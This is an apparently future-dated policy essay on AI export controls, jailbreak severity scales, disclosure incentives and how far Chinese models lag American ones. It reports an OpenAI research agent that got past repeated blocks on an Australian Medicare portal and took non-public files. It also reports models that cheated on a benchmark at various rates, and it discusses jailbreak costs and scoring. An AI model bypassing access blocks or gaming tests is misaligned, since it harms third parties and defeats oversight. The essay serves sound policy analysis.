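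The best existing model may not be a real alternative if its safeguards stop an attacker from using it. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break the safeguards of four models. It found that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from xAI's Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, and $24 was enough for cyber alone. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000. Someone working for a foreign intelligence service can afford either amount, but for an attacker with little money, the relevant comparison may be a weaker model that costs $24 to unlock.

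No developer can make the whole comparison alone. Anthropic can run its own model without safeguards, but it usually has to use its competitors' public versions, and it can't test models they haven't released. If a competitor's public model produces the same attack, Anthropic has shown that the attack is available elsewhere. It learns little from a refusal, which may come from a filter that a determined attacker could break. Anthropic's retest of Amazon's finding was therefore the kind of comparison a developer can do well, but it would have been much harder to show that no competitor could match the whole of Mythos 5.

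CAISI can do more of this because several companies give it models with reduced safeguards. Independent groups are also starting to compare firms' models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from the startup Gray Swan that covers 17 benchmarks. On one of them, models cheated to score well at rates from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such figures help a buyer choose a well-behaved model, but they don't measure how much a model would help a hacker.

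### How much one demonstration should change an official's mind

How much officials can learn from a worrying demonstration also depends on a comparison with other models. In an example with invented figures, officials start with a probability of 0.2 that a model, as sold, gives attackers an offensive ability they can't get elsewhere. Then someone shows them the model finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. If the model does give attackers such an ability, the chance of this demonstration is 0.9.

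Officials still need to know how likely the demonstration would be if the model offered nothing unique. Among 1,000 models like this one, 200 would have a unique ability, and 180 of those would produce the demonstration. If weaker models produce it with a probability of 0.6, then 480 of the other 800 would too, and only 180 of the 660 demonstrations, or about 27 per cent, would come from models with a unique ability. If that probability is 0.05 instead, only 40 of the 800 would produce it, and the proportion would rise to 180 of 220, or about 82 per cent.

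This is Bayes' rule, which can be written as follows, with *f* for the chance that a model without the unique ability produces the demonstration:

P(unique ability, given the demonstration) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × *f*)

| What officials know about weaker models | *f* | Probability of a unique ability |
|---|---|---|
| They rarely produce the demonstration | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Nothing, so both other values of *f* below 0.9 seem equally likely | 0.325 | 0.41 |
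| They often produce it | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| They produce it as often as a model with the ability | 0.9 | 0.20 |

In the last row, officials learn nothing from the demonstration. If Anthropic's retest is right, the exploit in Amazon's report is close to that row, because every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the code. Someone who sees a demonstration on Thursday evening and has to advise a minister by Friday is closer to the second row.

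Several weak demonstrations can together be strong evidence. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that officials received reports of jailbreaks from researchers at Amazon and several other companies. If six companies had each made an independent discovery with *f* at 0.6, the probability would rise to about 0.74, but it would stay at 0.27 if five of them were repeating what Amazon had found. Even separate discoveries would probably not be fully independent, since a weak model that can do one routine debugging task can usually do others.

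In this example, 0.27 is enough to justify a control if officials think that leaving a dangerous model uncontrolled would be more than about 2.7 times as bad as controlling a harmless one. At 0.82, they should impose the control unless they think that controlling a harmless model would be at least 4.5 times as bad as leaving a dangerous one uncontrolled. An official who is very afraid of missing a dangerous model can therefore accept Anthropic's comparison and still want the control, but should be able to explain why the control applies to Fable 5 and not to the other models that produce the same demonstration.

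### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, proposed a common scale so that developers and governments could discuss findings like Amazon's in the same terms. The July draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. A scorer judges four things:

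- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level, and can then raise the level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a database attack that appears in common tutorials is CJS-0.

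In November the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It scores each of the four factors from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The first two factors make up a severity rating, and the other two make up a likelihood rating. The top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model can do about as much as one without safeguards.

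Two hypothetical findings show how the scoring works. In finding A, a novice copies a one-line prompt from a public forum, and the model identifies a flaw in one program and writes code to trigger it. The prompt works for nothing else, and three cheaper models do the same task when asked. In finding B, a research team with special access and a large computing budget gets the model to behave as if it had no safeguards. The model can then find unknown flaws and write malware, but an expert has to guide it throughout.

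| Forum factor, scored 0 to 3 | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 0 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 |
| Simple total | 6 | 6 |

Simple addition would rank the two findings equally, which is wrong. The Forum avoids this by using capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. Under Anthropic's draft, finding A is CJS-0 once the scorer sees what the cheaper models can do. Amazon's finding, which led to an export order, would also get CJS-0, the lowest rating, if Anthropic's retest is right.

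Export officials should worry most about Finding B. The last two factors help a developer decide what to fix first, since most attackers will choose techniques that are easy to find and use. But the rule Commerce used in June concerns foreign military intelligence, whose services can hire experts and pay for months of work. Officials who use the scale for export decisions should therefore give these factors less weight. Anthropic's draft also scores discoverability as zero if a trusted researcher keeps a technique confidential, even though another team may have found it independently.

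### Objections to the scale

Critics can object that small uplifts add up. A jailbreak that raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point would cause about 200 additional successful attacks if 20,000 people each used it once. One that adds 50 percentage points but is usable by only ten experts would cause about five. Anthropic's draft partly allows for this by giving higher scores to techniques that are easy to find and use, and by counting a large enough saving in time or expertise as capability gain. The number of users doesn't matter if a jailbreak truly adds nothing. But if a scorer rounds a small gain down to zero, the scoring stops before anyone has considered how many people might use the jailbreak. Export controls would in any case be a poor remedy for thousands of petty attackers, many of whom live in the United States.

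Comparing models with their rivals also lets the industry's baseline rise. If each new model is 10 per cent more capable than the last, the eighth is more than twice as capable as the original, although no single release looked like a big step. The Frontier Model Forum writes that the strong cyber results of Mythos and GPT-5.5 did not reflect a sudden jump in capability. Gradual progress is reassuring about any one release, but it could let a large change go unnoticed. A careless developer can also raise the baseline, because a powerful model that costs $24 to unlock reduces the measured uplift from jailbreaking any competitor's model.

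Defenders of a moving baseline reply that it reflects the choices attackers actually have. Anthropic's draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that helped someone find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The lower rating is justified in this case because defenders can now find the flaw too. But if a rating falls only because attackers have more models to choose from, the world has become more dangerous and the scale doesn't show it. Officials could address this by also scoring each finding against the tools available on a fixed date, say 1 June 2026. A rise in scores against that fixed baseline would be a sign that they might need to control a whole class of models, even if no single product stood out.

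Another objection is that the companies that wrote the scale have models to sell. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes Anthropic as bidding to write rules that the whole industry may have to follow, although it also calls Amazon's June jailbreak finding minor, as Anthropic does. Anthropic benefits directly from a scale that would give that finding the lowest rating. The scale's supporters can reply that the companies are also rivals, and that Amazon, which reported the finding, helped draft the scale. But rivalry is a limited check, because all the companies would prefer officials to consider most jailbreaks minor.

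Who does the scoring probably matters more. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, has reported jailbreaks to several developers. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. With a common scale, a developer would at least have to say which of the four scores it disputed. Resolving a dispute over capability gain would still depend on tests of other companies' models, which the developer can run only in part and CAISI could run more fully. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime.

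## Does revealing more about a model bring more control?

A severity scale for jailbreaks only helps if developers report what they find, and developers deciding whether to report will consider how officials might respond. If officials impose export controls on the models they know to be dangerous, the most open company may face controls first, while a rival that stays silent about an equally dangerous model keeps selling it. This penalty for disclosure would give companies a reason to report less.

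Developers might instead exaggerate how dangerous their models are. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell freely is also telling investors that it is ahead of its competitors. It may want strict rules if it can afford to follow them and smaller rivals can't. Officials who believed these exaggerations would control more than they needed to.

In both cases a company knows something that officials don't, and it chooses what to tell them before they make a decision that affects the company. Economists worked out much of the theory of such choices in the early 1980s, and one of their first results suggests that withholding information shouldn't help the company at all.

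### Why silence can give a company away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a box of apples. Buyers know only that the box holds between zero and 100 apples, but the seller knows the exact number. The seller can say as little as he likes but can't lie, because buyers will count the apples afterwards. If he says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for "persuasion games", including one in which a regulated firm tries to influence a regulator.

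Suppose four developers have models with danger levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80. Each knows its own level and can prove it, and each wants to look as safe as possible. Officials know the four levels but not which firm has which. If all four stay silent, officials assume each is at 50, the average. The firms at 20 and 40 would look safer if they disclosed, so they do. Officials then know that the silent firms are at 60 and 80 and assume 70 for both, so the firm at 60 discloses too. That leaves one silent firm, which officials know is at 80. Economists call this unravelling.

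This example has no disclosure penalty. The firm at 80 looks equally dangerous whether or not it discloses, and the other three do better by disclosing. If officials control every model they believe to be at 60 or above, they control the two that actually are.

However, the result depends on the strong assumptions that officials draw the right conclusion from silence, that the firm knows its own level, and that officials can check what the firm says. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can verify even a statement like "I have reported everything I know", but no official could verify that about a frontier model.

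### When silence pays

People often aren't suspicious enough when others withhold information. In the experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and otherwise withheld it. Many recipients were "insufficiently skeptical" about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback.

If officials make this mistake and keep assuming a level of 50 for any silent firm, the firms at 60 and 80 will stay silent. The disclosure penalty is that a firm at 60 which disclosed anyway, out of conscience or because a law required it, would face controls while the silent firm at 80 would not. If officials saw silence as no cause for concern and assumed a level of 10, even the firm at 20 would lose by disclosing.

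Export officials are probably closer to this situation than to Grossman's. They need something to act on before they send a company a letter, so when nobody reports a problem they usually do nothing. They also rarely find out later what a silent company knew, so they get little feedback that would make them more suspicious.

Even sceptical officials may have time to review only some of a developer's many test results, so the developer could show them the most favourable ones. Milgrom considers a similar case, in which a buyer can take in only a few of the facts a seller has. The seller reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

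Unravelling can also fail when the firm may not know the answer. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold facts that would move the share price but do the business itself no harm. Economists usually take from this work the explanation that outsiders can't tell whether the manager has the facts. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* illustrates the idea with a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. He announces a good result but keeps quiet about a bad one, and buyers can't distinguish his silence from that of a seller whose test was inconclusive.

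Imagine 800 models, 200 at each of the four danger levels, and suppose that half the developers at each level have no clear results. Those 400 have nothing to disclose, and their models average 50. Another 200 developers know that their models are at 60 or 80 and stay silent. The average for all 600 silent developers is:

(400 × 50 + 100 × 60 + 100 × 80) / 600 ≈ 57

Officials who reason perfectly will therefore assume that a silent firm is at about 57. A firm that knows it is at 60 looks slightly safer if it says nothing, and a firm at 80 looks much safer.

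| How officials treat a silent firm | Which firms disclose | Danger level officials assume for a silent firm |
|---|---|---|
| They work out who would stay silent | 20, 40 and 60 | 80 |
| They always assume the overall average | 20 and 40 | 50 |
| They see no cause for concern | None | 10 |
| They know that half the firms lack clear results | Those that know they are at 20 or 40 | About 57 |

This describes frontier AI rather well, because developers discover what their models can do by testing, and no test is complete. A company that would rather not know about an ability can also test less, and then it isn't hiding anything it knows when it reports nothing.

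Unravelling can fail in a third way, when officials can't check a firm's claim. Grossman's example of such a claim is a doctor who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. If a firm wants only to look safe, faces no penalty for what it says, and can't be checked, it will always claim a level of 20, and officials will learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, show that such talk, now known as cheap talk, can still be useful if the two sides' interests partly agree. The speaker then reveals only a range that contains the truth, and the range can be narrower the closer their interests are.

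Suppose each of the four firms wants officials to rate its model 15 points less dangerous than it is. Each firm wants lighter rules, but it doesn't want officials to ignore a real danger, because a disaster would hurt the firm too. If officials believed exact figures, the firm at 40 would claim 20, which is closer to the 25 it wants, so officials would stop believing exact figures. They could still believe a firm that said only whether its model was at 80 or somewhere lower. They would assume 40, the average, for any model in the lower group. The firm at 80 wants them to assume 65, which is closer to 80 than to 40, so it would tell the truth. If the firms wanted ratings 25 points too low instead, the firm at 80 would want officials to assume 55, which is closer to 40. It would then claim to be in the lower group, and officials could no longer rely on even this rough report.

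If officials have the model, they can check a developer's benchmark results by rerunning the test, but they can't easily check its statement that it tried hard to elicit dangerous abilities. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts theories in which speakers can withhold information but not lie with theories in the tradition of Crawford and Sobel, in which speakers can lie without penalty. Developers are somewhere in between, because California penalises false statements about catastrophic risk but officials can't check most of what companies say.

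For ordinary goods that are hard to inspect, Grossman suggests a warranty against a failure buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. A developer could in principle promise to pay for the damage from any attack its model made possible, but victims would struggle to trace an attack to the model, and the damage could exceed what the company could pay.

The same reasoning applies to exaggeration. A developer that wanted to look dangerous would claim 80 whatever the true figure, so sensible officials would discount the claim. They have more reason to believe a warning if they can check it, or if giving it would hurt the company more than a false alarm could help it.

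### The publicity around Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general sale. The company said the model had found severe vulnerabilities in "every major operating system and web browser", including one that nobody had noticed for nearly three decades. The Indian Express writes that the claims alarmed regulators around the world.

The US government was already considering tests before release. According to Tom's Hardware, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the spring on a possible executive order, and an early draft would have made the tests mandatory. The order of 2 June made them voluntary, and the outlet says it was clearly a response to Mythos and other increasingly powerful models. The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed ten days later. The company that had made perhaps the most alarming public claims about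 its own model was now the only one under such an order.

That sequence would make sense if Anthropic was penalized for disclosing, but other explanations fit too. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, before the announcement, so the conflict can't have started with Anthropic's openness about Mythos Preview. The immediate cause of the export order was Amazon's report on a different product. The executive order applied to every developer, not only Anthropic.

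The best evidence that the publicity mattered is an official's statement to Axios that rival models were no threat because they hadn't reached Mythos's level. Anthropic had publicly described that level. But the NSA had been using Mythos since April and could have reached the same view without the announcements.

The April claims also made it harder to believe Anthropic's defence in June that other models could find the same flaws. The two positions are compatible, because the April claims were about the whole model and the June defence was about a few simple flaws. But an official who remembered the April claims could reasonably have been suspicious of the defence.

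Anthropic had reasons to exaggerate in April. By June it was preparing to list its shares, and it had recently been valued at $965 billion. Some of its claims could be checked, because software maintainers can confirm whether a reported flaw is real. Its judgement that the model was too dangerous for general sale was harder to check. UK AISI's network attack test and Epoch AI's index later supported the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, although the model's results on curl were unimpressive. Anthropic also gave up general sales of its best model for about two months, which would be an expensive way to advertise, although limiting access to a product can also attract attention.

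If Anthropic hoped its warnings would burden its rivals, the plan failed. The executive order's framework is voluntary, and the only binding control applied to Anthropic. A developer can gain from exaggerating its warnings when the resulting rules apply to everyone, but doing so is a considerable risk if officials can also restrict a single company by letter.

### What other developers revealed

OpenAI's disclosures had mixed results. After it showed officials what GPT-5.6 could do, they asked it to limit the model's release, which looks like a mild disclosure penalty. But its warning in August that GPT-6 Astra might be rated Critical led to no publicly known export control. OpenAI gave that warning less than two months after the order on Anthropic, so the order evidently hadn't deterred it from disclosing.

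One company's disclosure can also put pressure on others. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks followed when Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans. The theory of unravelling predicts roughly this, because investors start to wonder about the banks that haven't reported. At an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October about OpenAI's agents, Anthropic reported no Australian cases of its own, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Officials can't easily tell whether there were none or Anthropic hadn't found any.

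### OpenAI's 84-day delay

The hearing concerned a breach that OpenAI had taken weeks to discover. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), one of its internal agents was researching medical spending for an evaluation. The agent got past repeated blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved files that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

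Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* are counted from the first access, but OpenAI had known about the breach for only about a month of that time. OpenAI said it spent that month "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

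The email went to a public inbox for security tips, and staff didn't see it until the next afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email.

On 16 September, OpenAI published six other cases of misbehaviour by its models under a new reporting framework. The framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", which Tom's Hardware thinks explains why the Medicare breach was left out. The Australian government wasn't eager for publicity either. Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement", Information Age reports.

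OpenAI agreed at the hearing that Australia might not have found the breach without its email. After sending it, the company faced a government taskforce, a possible criminal investigation and questions in parliament, and the incident strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. A developer that found a similar breach and told nobody might have avoided this. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese mainly criticised how long OpenAI had taken and how it had made contact, so a prompt phone call in August would probably have caused less trouble than the late email. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches,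 which would remove some of the advantage of staying silent.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI waited because it feared regulation. Checking billions of runs takes time, and if a company reported every false alarm, the people receiving the reports would soon lose patience. Australia doesn't control exports of American models, so the case is evidence about the political damage disclosure can cause rather than about export controls.

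### Too few cases to tell

By the White House's account, the June order did not penalize disclosure. David Sacks blamed Anthropic for not acting on the jailbreak, and UC Today's *Why the US Restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* reports that the administration wanted the flaw fixed so it could lift the control. On this view, a developer that reports both a problem and a fix has little to fear. Officials withdrew the order once Anthropic had changed its safeguards, which gives this view some support. But Anthropic still lost sales and had to make promises about future releases. Sacks and Kwon also have a stake in persuading developers that openness is safe.

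A few cases cannot establish whether openness generally brings more control. Only one developer's models have been under a publicly known export order of this kind, and that developer was also in a dispute with the Pentagon. Even if officials picked one developer to control at random from four open and four secretive ones, they would pick an open one half the time.

More cases would help only if they included developers that keep their findings secret. If a company found a dangerous ability, told nobody and went on selling the model, outsiders would probably count it among the companies that had nothing to report.

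## How do estimates of Chinese models shape controls on chips and models?

American officials can use government contracts or the threat of a letter to get information from American developers, but they have little influence over what Chinese companies tell them. Yet many decisions about American exports depend on what those companies can do. If a Chinese model could already do everything Fable 5 does, stopping Anthropic from selling Fable 5 abroad would take little away from a Chinese intelligence service. The United States also restricts sales of advanced chips in order to slow down Chinese AI developers. To judge whether that works, officials need to know how much progress those developers have made and how much of it depended on American chips.

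The leading Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so CAISI can download a model and run it on its own servers without anyone's permission. But it can't test a model before the company releases the weights, or at all if the company keeps them private, and the weights don't show which chips the company used to train the model.

### What a small gap would prove

People could agree that the best Chinese model is six months behind the best American one and still draw opposite conclusions about export controls.

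The size of the gap between American and Chinese models can't show by itself that the controls have failed, though some conclude that they have. Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) draws this conclusion from GLM-5.2, a free open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai that did well on hacking tests soon after the order on Fable 5. A six-month gap means the controls have gained the United States four months if Chinese developers would have been only two months behind without them, but nothing if they would have been six months behind anyway. Nobody can observe the world without controls, but a leading Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be good evidence of failure.

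Others conclude that the controls might work well if everyone obeyed them, but that Chinese companies are evading them. A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that Chinese developers smuggle American-designed chips, use data centres abroad and distil American models. Investigators could test this using shipping records, inspections of data centres and American developers' logs. They would also have to show that the evasion made a difference, since a few hundred smuggled chips can't explain a model that needed 30,000.

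A small gap can also be an argument for tighter controls, because each month matters more when the lead is short. This argument rests partly on a judgement about what the lead is worth, and partly on a prediction that tighter controls would slow Chinese AI developers more than they would help Chinese chipmakers, which gain customers when American companies can't sell. The prediction is more plausible if Chinese developers are short of computing power, and there is some sign that they are. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped registering new users within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because it lacked capacity. But Moonshot was short of chips for serving customers, and had evidently had enough to train the model.

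A large gap would be just as ambiguous. It could mean that the controls were working or that nobody needed them.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

DeepSeek released R1, the model that first brought Chinese AI to wide attention, in January 2025, and CAISI tested it within a week. The former official writes in Just Security that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them.

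CAISI's (2025) report on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, also gives scores for R1 and two later DeepSeek models. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, DeepSeek's score rose from 16.7 per cent with R1 to 40.0 per cent with V3.1, released in August 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5, released the same month, scored 73.5 per cent. V3.1 was much closer to GPT-5 on a test of fixing real software bugs, at 54.8 per cent against 63.0, and was less than one point behind on a broad test of knowledge. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than V3.1.

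For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, CAISI (2026) converted such scores into a single lag of about eight months. It used a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the method finds the values that best fit the pattern of successes and failures, assuming that:

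P(the model solves the task) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then puts capability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

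DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek and CAISI may both be reporting honestly, because the gap depends on the test. V4 scored 90 per cent on a public set of hard science questions, against 91 for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not released, it scored 44 per cent against 60. Developers can't train on a test they have never seen, and CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions, so it is unlikely to have set the model up badly. However, outsiders can't repeat PortBench, and they may question whether the department that promotes American exports can test foreign competitors impartially.

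The gap looked smaller in the next evaluation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released on 16 June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks, it was similar to Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

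GLM-5.2 did not match the models that worried officials most. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into attacks, it captured 21.4 per cent of the available flags, while Mythos Preview captured 57.2 per cent. GLM-5.2 therefore did not make the June order pointless as a control on Mythos's strongest abilities, though it may have done so for the simple flaws in Amazon's report.

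CAISI ran the American models with their outer safeguards off and GLM-5.2 as any buyer could run it, so it compared what the models can do rather than what customers can get from them. This understates how useful the Chinese models are to an attacker. GLM-5.2 never refused to help with ExploitBench, and anyone who hosts it can remove whatever safeguards it has. The public versions of the American models block much of this work.

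CAISI (2026) finished this assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench. It did not run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. In the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of 10 attempts.

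The two institutes did not give K3's lag in months. They based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, because the way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run. Small differences in ExploitBench scores also deserve some caution, since GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent in this assessment and 21.4 per cent in CAISI's own.

### Why the estimates differ

| What the tests compared | Measured by | Nearest American match | Lag |
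|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber | CAISI | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Open-weight models, cyber | UK AISI | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, depending on the test | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, overall | Epoch AI | Not tied to one model | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3, cyber | UK AISI and CAISI | None given | None given |

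The estimates measure different things. Epoch AI compares the best open-weight models from any country with the best closed ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks, most of them public. CAISI compares China with the United States and includes tests that no developer has seen. Since DeepSeek V4 did worse on those tests, CAISI's method should give a longer lag. UK AISI looked only at hacking and gave a range for the lag because GLM-5.2 matched a newer American model on one type of test than on the other.

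The choice of tests affects estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 trails American models much more than statistical error does. The best American score on CAISI's scale rose by roughly 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4, or nearly 60 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek V4 was 28 points either way, or about half a month of progress at that rate. Using DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks instead of CAISI's moved the estimate by six months.

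A lag in months also can't be calculated until the follower catches up. K3 has not matched the American models that can take over a browser, so its lag on that ability is already as long as those models have existed, and it is still growing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts that with K3, which rivalled Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks ten weeks later. But most of those benchmarks didn't test dangerous hacking, and K3 did much worse on tests that did, so Amodei's estimate may still turn out to be right.

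People drop these distinctions when they repeat the figures. A July article in the National Law Review gives GLM-5.2's overall lag of six months but names Opus 4.6 as the model it matched. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 only on cyber, and Opus 4.6 was only four months old. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Commerce that Chinese models were potentially three to six months behind in "their technical and intelligence capabilities", and gave no separate figure for hacking. Officials need to know the gap in hacking to decide about Mythos 5, but the overall gap probably matters more for decisions about chips.

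### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

Officials need to know how Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American models, as well as how large the gap is. American developers have evidence that nobody else has, because distillation leaves traces in their customer logs.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. According to The Insider, Anthropic said the three had used more than 24,000 fake accounts for over 16 million exchanges, more than 3.4 million of them by Moonshot. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the House committee on China that month. In April Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began sharing data on such attempts through the Frontier Model Forum.

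Anthropic published totals and described how it linked the accounts to each company, but it did not publish the logs. The link is the hardest part to check. The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach, so the case depends on evidence that the accounts were working together and for whom. Internet addresses and payment details can be quite convincing evidence of both, but only to someone who can see them.

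The totals also don't show how much the copying helped. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected about 6.8 billion tokens, or 0.02 per cent of a training run of 30 trillion. Even that small a share could matter, because a few million good solutions to hard problems can be worth far more in the last stages of training than the same amount of ordinary text. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the model again without the copied answers.

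The accusation became more specific after K3 came out. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, posted on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic’s Fable" to develop K3 (Chiacu, Reuters). He added that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand, probably for training. He did not publish the information. Researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Beijing had already called such complaints by American companies groundless.

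Outsiders could check a little for themselves. After a screenshot circulated of K3 introducing itself as Claude, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, analysed many of K3's answers and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them. Anyone with the weights could repeat his test. But the internet contains a lot of text written by Claude, and a model trained on it may pick up the name even if its developer never opened a fake account. The test is better evidence that K3 learned from Claude's writing than that Moonshot obtained the writing by fraud, and it doesn't show that the writing came from Fable 5.

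Fable was on public sale from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, less than three weeks in total before K3's release on 16 July. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in that time to refine a nearly finished model, but probably not to build one with 2.8 trillion parameters from the start, unless it had access some other way. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. That would be consistent with Fable 5's safeguards, which pass most hacking requests to a weaker model, so a company copying its answers would learn little about hacking. But K3 might also be weak at hacking because Moonshot didn't train it for that.

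The accusers have much to gain from calling K3 a copy. It costs 40 per cent less than its American competitors and customers can run it themselves, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes it as a threat to the American companies' prices and valuations. If K3 is largely a copy, investors have less reason to worry that a cheaper rival has caught up on its own, and the government has more reason to restrict it. The White House might also prefer theft as the explanation, because it had approved sales of powerful chips to China six months earlier. However, Anthropic would probably not have invented its complaint, since it revealed that thousands of fake customers had got past the company's checks and it helps the argument that access to a model is an export.

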